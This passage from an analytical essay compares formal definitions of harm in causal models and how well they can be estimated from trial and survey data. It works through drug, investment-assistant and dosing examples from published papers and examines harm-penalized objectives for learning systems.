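This supports their choice of baseline, but not their figure of 10% for treatment 2. Either drug cuts deaths from 50% to 20%, so a trial that counted deaths would show no harm from either. A trial that counted fatal allergic reactions would show one for every five patients on treatment 2 and none in an untreated group. Counting these reactions as harm fits *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, which defines harm as the unwanted effects of an intervention. The default-action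 definition gives the same figures, 0% and 20%, if we block the arrow from *K* to *Q*, so that the disease does not kill the patients whom the drug would have killed. These figures arguably best explain why a doctor would prefer treatment 1.

However, reporting practice is not a very firm standard. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a review of 184 drug trials, 89% of which did not report who decided whether the drug had caused a harm.

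Beckers and colleagues, in turn, criticize the default-action definition for relying on but-for causation, for comparing each drug separately with no treatment instead of comparing all three options at once, and for taking no treatment as the default.

Blocking a path answers the complaint about but-for causation here, because the definition then counts the deaths from treatment 2 that it otherwise leaves out. The complaint about the default is stronger, because under that default a doctor who treats nobody does no harm, whereas the default-utility definition implies that she harms 46% of her patients.

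Sawant and Stensrud give an example that is relevant to the complaint about separate comparisons. They imagine three ways to treat latent tuberculosis and score the outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1) | 5/6 still have latent disease (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensive drug resistance (2) | 1/2 recover, with side effects (5) |
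| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop a lesser drug resistance (3) | 1/6 recover, without side effects (6) |

Suppose a doctor changes treatment whenever at least as many patients would gain as would lose. At least half would do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. She therefore switches from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, although at least two-thirds of her patients would do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics. The average score is 3.5 for all three options.

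This circle arises because the baseline changes at each step and because the rule counts patients instead of measuring how much they gain or lose. Richens and colleagues keep one default throughout, which gives each drug a single expected harm, so the drugs can be ranked without a circle. Comparing all the options at once also avoids the problem. The example therefore shows a problem with updating the default after every decision, but not with having a default at all.

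### One certain victim or many small risks

Adding up expected harm across people can hide how a policy distributes it. Beckers and colleagues compare a policy that is certain to harm one person with a policy that gives each of *n* people a 1/*n* chance of the same harm. Both policies have the same total expected harm, but psychologists have found that people are especially troubled by singling out a victim. Similarly, if a policy does one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a population of 100,000, the total is 1,000 whether the victims are a random sample or all come from one poor minority.

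Beckers and colleagues think that suitable defaults avoid some of these problems. Suppose a hospital could save five dying patients by killing Billy, a healthy passer-by, for his organs. They say that if the default is for everyone to stay in their current state of health, killing Billy harms him and sparing him harms nobody. But the patients are about to die, so they will not stay in their current state. If their default is to be ill but alive, at a utility of 0.5, sparing Billy harms each of them by 0.5, for a total harm of 2.5, compared with 1 for killing him. To get the intended answer, the modeller has to make death the default for the patients.

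For the spread of risk, Beckers and colleagues draw on Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*. Heidari and colleagues use probability weighting, the finding that people tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A weighting function *w* replaces each probability *p* with the value that people act on. One standard choice, from the economist Drazen Prelec, is

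*w*(*p*) = exp(−(−ln *p*)^α),

where α is between 0 and 1, and a lower α means more distortion. If each person either suffers one unit of harm or none, the weighted harm of a policy is the sum of *w*(*p*) over everyone affected. Heidari and colleagues imagine allocating one unit of harm among 100 people. With α = 0.5, the totals are:

| Who bears the risk | Probability for each | Weighted probability | Weighted harm |
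|---|---|---|---|
| Bob alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two people | 1/2 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| Three people | 1/3 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| All 100 | 1/100 | 0.12 | 11.7 |

Heidari and colleagues prove that with this function, the total is lowest with two people at 50% each, whatever the value of α. They see the same pattern in some American executions by lethal injection. Two people threw switches at the same time, and a computer chose at random which syringe to use and then erased the record, so neither could be sure of having killed the prisoner.

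### Where weighting goes wrong

In the table, a lottery among 100 people is almost twelve times as bad as certain harm to Bob, so the table does not explain why singling out one victim is especially horrifying.

With larger populations, weighting gives absurd results. In another example from Heidari and colleagues, a company's toxic waste either gives three people a deadly disease for certain or exposes three million people to a one-in-a-million chance of it. The expected number of victims is three in both cases. With α = 0.5, the weighted harm is 3 for the certain victims and about 73,000 for the spread-out risk. A program that minimized weighted harm would kill 70,000 people for certain rather than expose three million to that risk. Heidari and colleagues offer weighting as a description of how people react to policies and do not claim that policymakers should follow it.

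Beckers and colleagues want to use weighting in the measure of harm itself, but they point out that people sometimes ignore small probabilities instead of exaggerating them. In their example, a manufacturer must decide whether its driverless cars should travel at the speed limit or at 80% of it. One trip in a million at the limit ends in a fatal crash, and a slower trip is half as likely to do so. The utility is 1 for a quick trip, 0.9 for a slower one and −1,000,000 for death. With a default of 1, the expected harm is about 0.5 at the limit and 0.1 at the lower speed, yet most people in the example prefer the faster car even when they know the risks. If the program treats a probability of one in two million as 0, the expected harm at the limit falls to 0, and the faster car becomes the less harmful choice, in line with most people's preference.

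But the faster policy still causes one extra death in every two million trips. Exaggerating a risk can also kill people. Beckers and colleagues cite Gerd Gigerenzer's finding that deaths rose significantly because many Americans drove instead of flying after the September 11, 2001 attacks.

Beckers and colleagues also use weighting to answer a puzzle from Norcross. One premature death seems worse than five million moderate headaches, and the headaches seem worse than a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of five million people. Yet that risk seems worse than one death, so the judgments form a circle. Beckers and colleagues reply that Norcross describes the risk in two ways. When he compares it with headaches, the risk comes from driving out to buy painkillers. When he compares it with a death, it comes from a poisonous gas threatening a city. People ignore the familiar risk and exaggerate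 the frightening one, so the two risks have different weighted harms and the judgments don't form a circle.

This may well explain the intuitions, but either risk would kill five people on average. Beckers and colleagues suggest that people may reasonably accept the risk of driving because they value being able to drive whenever they like. If so, a designer should include that value in the utilities, because putting it in the weights would distort the program's estimate of how many people will die.

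Beckers and colleagues' formula also has a technical fault. It weights the probability of each context separately, whereas Heidari and colleagues weight each person's overall probability of harm. For example, if someone suffers one unit of harm in a single context with a probability of 0.01, Prelec's function with α = 0.5 gives a weighted harm of 0.12. If we add the last digit of the person's phone number to the model as a background factor that affects nothing, the context splits into ten, each with a probability of 0.001, and the weighted harm rises to 0.72. Weighting the person's overall probability of each amount of harm would avoid this.

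Beckers and colleagues propose a separate penalty to protect groups. The modeller lists in advance the groups that a policy must not single out. The program adds up the harm to everyone, then adds a fixed penalty if the average harm in a listed group exceeds the average in the whole population by more than a chosen margin. If the 1,000 victims all come from a listed group of 5,000, the average harm is 0.2 in the group and 0.01 overall, so a margin of 0.1 triggers the penalty, whereas choosing the victims at random would not trigger it.

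A group can also consist of one person, which would help explain why a single death seems worse than any number of headaches. But a fixed penalty for harming a group only raises the number of headaches needed to outweigh the death. If every available policy harms some listed group, the penalties cancel out, even if one policy harms its group far more than the others harm theirs.

### Benefit and the default interval

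Richens and colleagues define benefit as the reverse of harm. Beckers and colleagues replace the single default with an interval. An outcome can be a harm only if it falls below the interval, and a benefit only if it falls above.

In their example, guests at a child's birthday party usually bring a gift worth between $15 and $20. Suppose the child's utility is the price of the gift, and a guest could spend any amount. A $10 gift then harms the child by $5, a $30 gift benefits her by $10, and a $17 gift does neither. Going from a $10 gift to a $30 one raises her utility by 20 but removes a harm of only 5 and adds a benefit of only 10. This violates the theorem of Richens and colleagues that benefit minus harm equals the gain in utility. A program that considered only harm and benefit would rank a $15 gift and a $20 gift equally, although the child would prefer the second. The interval fits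 ordinary speech about gifts and tips, but a program that used it would still need utility to break ties.

### The cost of computing harm

Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an action harmed someone is DP-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in the class NP. Given the right evidence, a computer can quickly check a "yes" answer to an NP problem or a "no" answer to a co-NP problem. A DP problem combines one question of each kind, and its answer is "yes" only if both answers are "yes".

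For harm, the NP question is whether some alternative action, with some set of variables held fixed, would have led to a better outcome. One calculation can check a given action and set, but finding a pair that works may mean searching through a vast number of sets. The co-NP question is whether the cause is minimal, as condition AC3 requires. A single smaller part of the cause that also worked would show that it is not. "Complete" means the problem is as hard as any in DP, so the time needed to solve it probably grows exponentially with the number of variables.

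Finding the amount of harm takes only a few more steps. The program lists the possible amounts in order, checks whether the harm is at least as large as the middle one, discards the half of the list that this rules out, and repeats until one amount is left. With 1,000 possible amounts, it needs about ten checks, though each may be hard to carry out.

Beckers and colleagues expect assessing harm to take far less work than in the worst case, even for large policy decisions with many variables, because many people are in similar situations. They add that the quicker but-for test is often enough. It would not be enough for the two drugs, though, because they count as equally harmful under that test.

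## One patient, two possible outcomes: whether harm can be learned from data

The harm figures for the two drugs with the same survival rate came from a complete causal model, which doctors rarely have. A doctor is more likely to have the results of a trial, in which each patient either got the drug or did not. If a man took treatment 2 and died, nobody saw what would have happened to him without it.

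### What trial results leave open

Suppose that a share *p* of patients survive with a drug and a share *q* survive without it. Let *h* be the share who would die with the drug but live without it. These are the patients whom the drug harms on the default-action definition, if the default is no treatment. Together, *p*, *q* and *h* fix the size of all four groups:

| | Would live without the drug | Would die without the drug |
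|---|---|---|
| Would live with the drug | *q* − *h* | *p* − *q* + *h* |
| Would die with the drug | *h* | 1 − *p* − *h* |

No group can have a negative size, so *h* cannot be greater than *q* or 1 − *p*, and it cannot be less than *q* − *p*. Hence

max{0, *q* − *p*} ≤ *h* ≤ min{*q*, 1 − *p*}.

Every value in this range fits the trial equally well, so a larger trial would not help.

For both drugs, *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.5, so each drug harms between 0 and 20% of patients. The figures of 0% for treatment 1 and 10% for treatment 2 come from the model that Richens and colleagues assumed. If every patient with the allergy were robust, for example, treatment 2 would harm 20% of patients with the same survival rate. The figures of 16% and 20% under the default-utility definition also depend on an assumed model.

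Companies that test changes to a website have the same problem. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, imagines a test in which half of the users shown each version click. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have led half of the users to start clicking and the other half to stop. He proves that data can determine the exact share of people harmed only if, for every kind of person the researcher can distinguish, at least one of the two options gives everyone of that kind the same outcome. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this "a most unusual state of affairs".

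A researcher can also get an exact figure by assuming how closely a patient's two possible outcomes are correlated. Li, Wu and Shi (2026) do this in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, but they recommend trying a range of values because no data can reveal the correlation.

### Narrower bounds from patient characteristics

The bounds become narrower if the researcher can sort patients into groups. Kallus calculates bounds for each group and averages them, weighting each group by its size. He proves that these are the tightest bounds the data allow.

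Suppose a blood test splits the patients into two groups of equal size. 90% of those who test positive are robust, meaning they would recover without treatment, compared with 10% of those who test negative. Resistance to treatment 1 and allergy to treatment 2 are equally common in both groups.

| Test result | Survival, no treatment | Survival, treatment 1 | Survival, treatment 2 | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
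|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 90% | 96% | 80% | 0–4% | 10–20% |
| negative | 10% | 64% | 80% | 0–10% | 0–10% |
| all patients | 50% | 80% | 80% | 0–7% | 5–15% |

Without the blood test, the probability of harm could be anywhere from 0 to 20% for both treatments. With it, treatment 2 looks more harmful, although the ranges still overlap slightly. A perfect test for robustness would separate the half of patients who would survive without treatment from the half who would die. Each range would then narrow to a single value, 0% for treatment 1 and 10% for treatment 2.

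But a doctor who has the test results can use them without thinking about individual harm. Patients who test positive survive more often with no treatment than with treatment 2, so she would not give them treatment 2. If she gives them treatment 1 and everyone else treatment 2, 88% of her patients survive.

Kallus also proves that if there are two options and each group gets the one with the better average outcome, the lower bound on the share of people who would have done better with the other option is always 0. The data can therefore never show that anyone would have done better with the other option, and they can rarely rule it out.

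### What patients choose for themselves

In *Personalized Decision Making* (2022), Mueller and Pearl narrow the bounds by combining a trial with a survey. In their invented example, a drug raises survival from 21% to 49% in a trial, for both men and women. Once the drug is on sale, a survey finds that 70% of each sex choose to take it. Among men, 70% of those who take it survive, as do 70% of those who avoid it. Among women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who avoid it.

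The men who avoid the drug and survive make up 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of all men. In the trial, 21% of men survived without the drug. If the men in the trial were like those in the survey, the avoiders account for all of these survivors, so none of the men who choose the drug would have lived without it. Similarly, the men who choose it and survive make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all men, which is the whole survival rate with the drug in the trial. So none of the avoiders would have lived if they had taken it. The same reasoning gives the figures for women:

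| Group | Share of that sex | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who choose the drug | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Men who avoid it | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Women who choose the drug | 70% | 27% | 0% |
| Women who avoid it | 30% | 100% | 70% |

The drug therefore harms 21% of men and saves 49%. It saves about 28% of women and harms none, because all the women who choose it would have died without it and all those who avoid it would have lived with it. Although the trial alone showed no difference between the sexes, Mueller and Pearl conclude that a woman should take the drug without hesitation, while for a man the risk is "a serious cause for concern".

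The survey adds this information because people's choices depend on hidden facts that also affect their survival, such as how ill they are. This dependence normally makes surveys misleading about a drug's effects, but here it reveals harm. Among men, 70% survive when they choose for themselves and only 49% do when they all take the drug, so at least 21% would survive without the drug but die with it.

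Mueller and Pearl chose their numbers to give exact answers. If 60% rather than 70% of the men in each survey group had survived, the bounds on harm to men would have been 11% and 21%. If 71% of the men who chose the drug had survived, those survivors would have made up 49.7% of all men, which is more than the trial results allow, so the two studies would have contradicted each other.

Dawid and Senn doubt that anyone can combine real studies in this way. They cite the TARGET study of patients with osteoarthritis, which compared lumiracoxib with naproxen at some centres and with ibuprofen at others. The two halves had nearly identical protocols, but their patients differed in important ways from the start, and even the patients on lumiracoxib had different outcomes in the two halves. A trial and a survey are likely to differ more than these halves did. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge in a footnote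 that trials recruit by strict health criteria, and that taking part creates fears and expectations that can affect the response to treatment.

This is a strong objection to exact figures such as 0% and 21%, but a weaker one to the conclusion that the drug harms some men, because the evidence for harm would disappear only if survival in the survey fell from 70% to 49%.

### Whether doctors should use the probability of harm

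Mueller and Pearl think a decision about one patient should depend on both the treatment's average effect and how likely it is to benefit or harm that patient. Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided". They would give a treatment whenever it raises the chance of recovery among patients with the same known characteristics. No other rule using the same information can produce more recoveries.

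They illustrate this with a man from Mueller and Pearl's example whose preference about the drug is unknown. Suppose his doctor takes "first, do no harm" to mean that the probability of benefit must be more than three times the probability of harm. She withholds the drug, because 49% is less than three times 21%. If every doctor did the same, 21% of such men would survive instead of 49%. Mueller and Pearl do not propose this rule, but any rule that gives extra weight to harm will sometimes lead to more deaths in this way.

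Dawid and Senn also point out that it would be better to find out what the man would choose. If men who want the drug get it and the others do not, 70% survive. The doctor can see this from the survival rates in the table, without asking what would have happened to any particular man. On this view, Mueller and Pearl's survey is still valuable, but for a different reason: it shows which men to treat.

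In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) distinguish two meanings of harm. Counterfactual harm occurs when a treated patient does worse than he would have without the treatment. Interventionist harm occurs when a patient gets a treatment although people with the same relevant characteristics do better on average without it. A patient who dies of an unforeseeable allergy to a treatment may have suffered counterfactual harm, but not interventionist harm.

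They argue that the interventionist meaning fits medical ethics at least as well. A doctor can meet the standard of care by giving a treatment that trials have found to be no worse than the alternative, even if it kills some patients who would otherwise have lived. Their best argument is that policymakers are easier to hold accountable under the interventionist meaning. Anyone can count how many patients survive under a policy, but nobody can directly check whether it has reduced counterfactual harm, because almost no patient ever learns what would have happened under the other option. They say they promote neither approach, but warn that if policymakers try to minimize counterfactual harm, "in general, more people will die".

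In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud claim that the two analyses always agree about whether there is harm. This is true of harm that data can prove. In the blood-test example, the lower bound on harm from treatment 2 is 5% only because patients who test positive do worse on it than with no treatment, and this also counts as interventionist harm. Without the blood test, neither analysis detects harm from treatment 2. The analyses can still lead to different decisions, because a doctor who gives extra weight to harm may refuse a drug when the upper bound on its harm is high.

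The interventionist meaning is less useful after a patient has died and his family asks whether the treatment killed him. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that American courts hold a doctor liable only if the patient was certain to die with the treatment and to live without it, and experiments can establish both. On that reading of the law, the family of the man whose tumour the hospital's AI system missed would have no claim, even if he would have had a 60% chance of surviving with a human reader. People who want to know the probability that a decision caused a death still need a counterfactual.

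In the 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues call this debate a simplified version of their own dispute with Richens and colleagues. Mueller and Pearl's probability of harm is the expected harm under the default-action definition when the default is no treatment and there are only two possible outcomes. Dawid and Senn's rule is the special case in which harm gets no extra weight. The objections to but-for causation and to the choice of default therefore also apply to Mueller and Pearl, and the objections to maximizing expected utility apply to Dawid and Senn and to Sarvet and Stensrud.

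For the men in the example, the doctor's decision can depend on the choice of default. If the default is to give the drug, withholding it harms 49% of them and benefits 21%. A doctor who requires the benefit to be more than three times the harm must then give the drug, but if the default is no treatment, she must withhold it. The extra weight on harm favours whichever option is the default, so she needs an independent reason for her choice of default before applying it.

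### Deciding without an exact figure

Dawid and Senn also complain that the probability of harm usually remains unknown, which would make a rule based on it useless. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, set the ethical dispute aside and answer this practical objection. If a doctor subtracts harm from survival with a weight λ, she should give the drug when *p* − *λh* is greater than *q*, or equivalently when

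*h* < (*p* − *q*)/*λ*.

She can apply this rule without knowing *h*, as long as the upper bound on *h* is below the threshold. Requiring benefit to be more than three times harm corresponds to λ = 2. In Mueller and Pearl's trial the drug raises survival by 28 percentage points, so the threshold is 14%. Dawid and Senn give an example with the same trial results but a different survey, where the harm could be anywhere from 0 to 12%. They use it to show that the harm remains unknown, but Watson and Beckers point out that 12% is low enough to justify treatment.

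The same method works for the two drugs with equal survival rates, and it needs no causal model. Each drug raises survival by 30 points and harms at most 20% of patients, so either is better than no treatment for any weight below 1.5. However, the method cannot show which drug is better, because their bounds are identical without further information.

When the upper bound is too high, Watson and Beckers lower it with an assumption they call stochastic monotonicity. They allow a patient's outcome to depend partly on chance, even when all its causes are fixed, and assume that the drug never lowers a patient's chance of recovery. In their own example, which uses the same trial results, the survey data lower the upper bound from 21% to 16%, still above the threshold of 14%. The assumption lowers it to 11.5%, so a doctor with λ = 2 can give the drug.

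| Evidence and assumptions | Possible harm | Decision when λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trial only | 0–21% | undecided |
| Trial and survey | 0–16% | undecided |
| Trial, survey and stochastic monotonicity | 0–11.5% | give the drug |

The assumption needs support from outside the data. Watson and Beckers give a test for whether the assumption is compatible with the results, but a drug can pass even if it is false. Treatment 2 would pass in a trial because it raises survival overall, even though, in the model of Richens and colleagues, it lowers the chance of survival from 1 to 0 for robust patients with the allergy.

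Allowing for chance also changes what the probability of harm measures. Suppose patients have a 50% chance of recovery whether or not they take a sugar pill, and the result is pure luck. By Watson and Beckers' method, the probability that a patient would die with the pill and recover without it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. They recognise that even an ineffective treatment can have a positive probability of harm, and suggest using that level as a guide when choosing λ. But most people would say the pill harms nobody. If survival with each of the two drugs were also pure luck, and the model contained only the treatment and the outcome, both drugs would have a harm of 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. Adding a variable for whether treatment 1 takes effect would bring its harm back to 0, because a patient for whom it did nothing would have died anyway. So the finding of zero harm for treatment 1 depends on how much of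 the mechanism the modeller includes.

### Two drugs with the same outcomes

Mueller and Pearl use an example to test whether options with the same survival rate should ever rank differently. In a trial, 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug may affect nobody's survival, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. It also relieves pain temporarily. Mueller and Pearl say that everyone would take the drug if it affected nobody's survival, but if it saved some patients and killed others, those who could bear the pain would avoid it.

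This reaction is hard to justify for a patient who cannot find out which group she is in. Her risk of death is 10% with or without the drug, and taking it relieves her pain. If she also minds how she dies, her doctor can include that in her utilities.

The difference matters much more to a researcher. If the drug saves some patients and kills others, a test that identified them could prevent every death, but if the drug affects nobody's survival, no such test could help. A perfect test would let doctors withhold a drug from exactly the patients it would harm, raising survival from *p* to *p* + *h*. The share harmed is therefore the largest gain that better selection of patients could bring, compared with giving everyone the drug. For Mueller and Pearl's men, perfect selection would raise survival from 49% to 70%. In the model of Richens and colleagues, it would raise survival from 80% to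 90% for treatment 2 but bring no gain for treatment 1, so the more harmful drug may be the better one to study further.

Until such a test exists, a doctor can prefer treatment 1 without lowering the survival rate, which is the same for both drugs. Dawid and Senn's ethical objection applies only when avoiding harm reduces the number of recoveries, as it would if treatment 2 had a survival rate of 81% and the doctor still refused to use it.

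She may not need counterfactuals to justify this preference. If doctors record fatal allergic reactions as part of the outcome, the two drugs have different outcomes, and a doctor can give deaths from the drug a lower utility than deaths from the disease. This is an interventionist utility in Sarvet and Stensrud's sense, because it depends only on what happens under the treatment the patient receives. If even the recorded causes of death were the same for both drugs, a patient would have no reason to prefer one, and a doctor could not use those records to support a claim that one was more harmful.

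## An investment assistant, a drug dose and a decision aid: harm limits in learning systems

A doctor who prefers treatment 1 can simply prescribe it. A program will act on that preference only if the preference is part of its objective, the quantity that the program maximizes. Richens and colleagues therefore replace the user's utility *U* with a harm-penalized utility,

*V* = *U* − *λh*,

where *h* is the harm under the default-action definition and *λ* is a weight that they call harm aversion. If *λ* is 0, the program ignores harm. If it is positive, the program gives up some utility to reduce harm, and if it is negative, the program gives up utility to cause more.

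An action's gain in expected utility over the default is its expected benefit minus its expected harm. If the program subtracts a further *λ* times the expected harm, it departs from the default only when the expected benefit is at least (1 + *λ*) times the expected harm.

### Three ways to manage Alice's investment

In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has invested $80 in the stock market. Her return follows a normal distribution with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100, so she may lose money. She asks an AI assistant to manage the investment, and it has three options. It can multiply the investment by any number *K* from 0 to 20, which multiplies the return by *K*. It can make a trade that is certain to add $10 to the return. Or it can cancel the investment and give Alice her $80 back. The default is to leave the investment alone.

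| Action | Expected return | Standard deviation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the investment alone | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Multiply it by 20 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $158 |
| Make the trade | $110 | $100 | $0 |
| Cancel | $80 | $0 | $51 |

Multiplying the investment harms Alice only if it loses money, which has a probability of 16%. Averaged over all outcomes, good and bad, her losses come to $8.33, so multiplying by *K* does an expected harm of 8.33(*K* − 1). Cancelling harms her whenever the market would have paid more than $80. (The formula in the appendix by Richens and colleagues gives about $31 for cancelling because of a sign error, which does not affect the assistant's choice.)

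An assistant that maximizes the expected return multiplies the investment by 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

The usual remedy in finance is to penalize variance. Suppose a second assistant scores each action by its expected return minus the variance times a weight *w*. Multiplying by *K* scores 100*K* − 10,000*wK*², which reaches its maximum of 1/(4*w*) at *K* = 1/(200*w*). The trade scores 110 − 10,000*w*, and cancelling always scores 80.

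| Weight *w* | Multiply by the best *K* | Make the trade | Cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 125 | 90 | 80 |
| 0.003 | 83 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.0035 | 71 | 75 | 80 |

The trade scores higher than cancelling only at weights below 0.003, and at those weights multiplying the investment scores higher still. The second assistant therefore never takes the free $10. As the weight rises, it switches directly from enlarging the investment by 60% to cancelling it. Richens and colleagues explain that a variance penalty treats the market's ups and downs as if the assistant had caused them. The trade leaves those ups and downs unchanged, so it gets the full penalty.

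However, if the trade added more than $11.25, the second assistant would choose it at some weights. At higher weights, it would still cancel the investment, giving up a gain that carries no extra risk.

A third assistant scores each action by its return minus *λ* times its harm. The trade does no harm, so it scores 110 at any weight. Multiplying by 20 scores 2,000 − 158*λ*, so the assistant chooses it until *λ* reaches about 11.9 and makes the trade above that weight. It never cancels, because the trade gives a better return and does no harm.

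This assistant identifies the harmless gain, but it is far from cautious. With *λ* = 10, it requires the benefit to be 11 times the harm and still multiplies the investment by 20. Alice then has a 16% chance of losing money, and if she does, she loses $1,050 on average. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that a harm-averse program can still handle risk badly. If Alice is afraid of large losses, her utility function has to reflect that, because the harm penalty does not.

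The third assistant's sensible behavior also depends on its default. If the default were to return the $80, as it might be for a client who normally keeps her money in cash, the trade would have an expected harm of about $27 because it would expose Alice to the market. Like the second assistant, the third would then never make the trade. It would multiply the investment by 20 at any weight below about 10.7 and cancel it at any higher weight.

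### Why scores based on outcomes can fail

Programmers might try to avoid harm without modelling it. Suppose clinicians give a medical program a lower score for a death after treatment 2 than for a death after treatment 1. The program then learns to prefer treatment 1 without calculating any counterfactual. Its score depends only on the action, the outcome and facts that the action cannot affect, such as the patient's history. Richens and colleagues ask whether such a program stays safe when circumstances change.

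Their test is modest. An action fails it if some other action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. Such an action is needlessly harmful. (Richens and colleagues call it "strictly harmful", but this has nothing to do with strict harm under the default-utility definition.) They then prove three theorems:

- Theorem 2: A program that maximizes harm-penalized utility with a positive weight never chooses a needlessly harmful action in any environment.
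- Theorem 3: If a program maximizes the user's utility, some change in how outcomes arise makes a needlessly harmful action one of its best options.
- Theorem 4: The same is true of any other score based on actions and outcomes, provided that there are at least two actions besides the default.

Theorems 3 and 4 assume that the outcome matters enough to the user. For example, they do not apply to a patient who would rather die treated than live untreated.

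Theorem 2 holds because, if another action had at least as much utility and did less harm, its penalized score would be higher and the program would have chosen it. The proof of Theorem 3 uses a changed environment in which the default and another action have the same expected utility, and what happens under one is independent of what would have happened under the other. The default then does no harm and the other action does some, but a program that maximizes utility could choose either.

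Two imaginary worlds show how the proof of Theorem 4 works. In both, the survival rate is 50% with no treatment, with a tablet and with an injection. In the first world, the tablet has no effect on anyone. In the second, it saves everyone who would have died untreated and kills everyone who would have lived. In both worlds, the injection's results are unrelated to what would have happened without treatment, so it kills half of the patients who would have lived untreated, or a quarter of all patients.

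| Option | Survival in both worlds | Harm in the first world | Harm in the second world |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Tablet | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Injection | 50% | 25% | 25% |

If a score depends only on actions and outcomes, the tablet has the same average score in both worlds, and so does the injection. A program that uses the score to choose between them therefore ranks them the same way in both worlds. If it ranks the tablet higher, it does needless harm in the second world, and if it ranks the injection higher, it does needless harm in the first. Retraining does not help, because both worlds produce the same data.

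### How far the theorems reach

A program that maximizes utility fails in this way only when another action has exactly the same expected utility, because its chosen action already has the highest. When treatment 2 had a survival rate of 81%, choosing it was not needlessly harmful, because the extra harm came with a survival rate one percentage point higher. Theorem 3 does not cover this near-tie, which is the case that would worry most doctors.

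Scores that depart from utility can fail even when the two treatments are not tied. Suppose the clinicians' feedback leads the program to count each death after treatment 2 as two deaths. The manufacturer then changes treatment 2 so that it saves 85% of patients and never kills anyone who would have lived. A new ingredient in treatment 1 causes allergic reactions, so that it still saves 80% but now harms 10%. Treatment 1 scores 0.80, while treatment 2 scores 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70. The program keeps choosing treatment 1, although it is now less effective and more harmful than treatment 2.

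Theorem 4 also has an exception that is missing from its statement. An objective that always favours the default is never needlessly harmful, because the default does zero harm and no action can do less. The proof avoids this case by making the agent choose among other options. A medical objective that always favoured no treatment would be of little use, so the theorem still applies to ordinary scores, but the exception shows how much the test favours the default.

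The theorems show only that a harmful change exists. Richens and colleagues construct it for the proof and do not estimate how often a hospital or an investment firm would meet anything like it. The theorems also do not rule out new feedback. The program retrains with its old scoring rule, whereas real clinicians would probably notice the allergic reactions to treatment 1 and change their scores.

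The comparison with harm-penalized utility is also uneven. Theorem 2 covers any changed environment, but only because the program receives the correct causal model of that environment. No trial could distinguish the two imaginary worlds, so if a program with a harm penalty had to learn from survival data alone, it would be as unable as the others to determine which world it was in.

The program could still use the upper bound on harm, which Richens and colleagues recommend when the model is unknown. The bound is 50% for both the tablet and the injection in both worlds, so the program would withhold both treatments. Using the bound guarantees that any treatment the program does give has a benefit at least 1 + *λ* times its harm.

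Richens and colleagues also suggest that deep-learning models could supply approximate counterfactuals. One such model takes a brain scan of a patient with multiple sclerosis and generates the scan she would have had without the disease. Comparing her predicted health on the two scans would then measure the harm. Nobody can check the generated scan against the one she would actually have had, so errors in the model carry over into the estimate. The theorems are best read as an argument that avoiding harm requires causal knowledge beyond the outcome data. A system with a counterfactual objective needs that knowledge and must get it from another source.

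### Two milligrams less aripiprazole

Richens and colleagues applied the penalty to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a dose-response model that other researchers had fitted to several randomized trials with schizoaffective patients. The outcome is the improvement in symptoms on a standard rating scale, and the default is a dose of zero.

The average improvement is greatest at 19.3 mg a day. With *λ* = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. A dose slightly below 17.3 mg would reduce the expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the drug's effect. Richens and colleagues conclude that ignoring harm while maximizing utility often leads to extreme harm.

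The absolute amounts make this less alarming. The published parameters of the model imply the following:

| Daily dose | Average improvement (points) | Expected harm (points) | Patients worse off than untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.3 mg | 10.4 | 0.005 | 0.4% |
| 17.3 mg | 10.3 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 16.3 mg | 10.2 | 0.0005 | 0.06% |

The dose in the last row achieves the 90% reduction. It avoids about 0.005 points of harm but lowers average improvement by 0.2 points, so roughly 40 points of improvement are lost for each point of harm avoided. This is why the weight has to be so large before the dose changes much. A patient could reasonably decide that avoiding such a small harm is not worth losing that much improvement.

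The harm is also small because the model defines utility as the change in symptoms alone. Side effects, which are what most people mean by a drug's harms, therefore do not count. Another reason is that the model assumes everything else that affects a patient's symptoms would have had the same effect at every dose, so these influences cancel when the program compares a patient with her untreated self. A trial that gives each patient one dose cannot confirm this assumption. In a meta-analysis, random effects usually describe how average results differ between trials, so the 0.4% may be a poor measure of how individual patients differ.

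Richens and colleagues use the same model to show how a sensible-looking objective can go wrong. They add a source of variation whose standard deviation is 10 points in untreated patients and falls by half a point with each milligram. An objective that penalizes variance then chooses a dose between 16.7 and 19.3 mg. They say this dose has less utility and does more harm than 19.3 mg.

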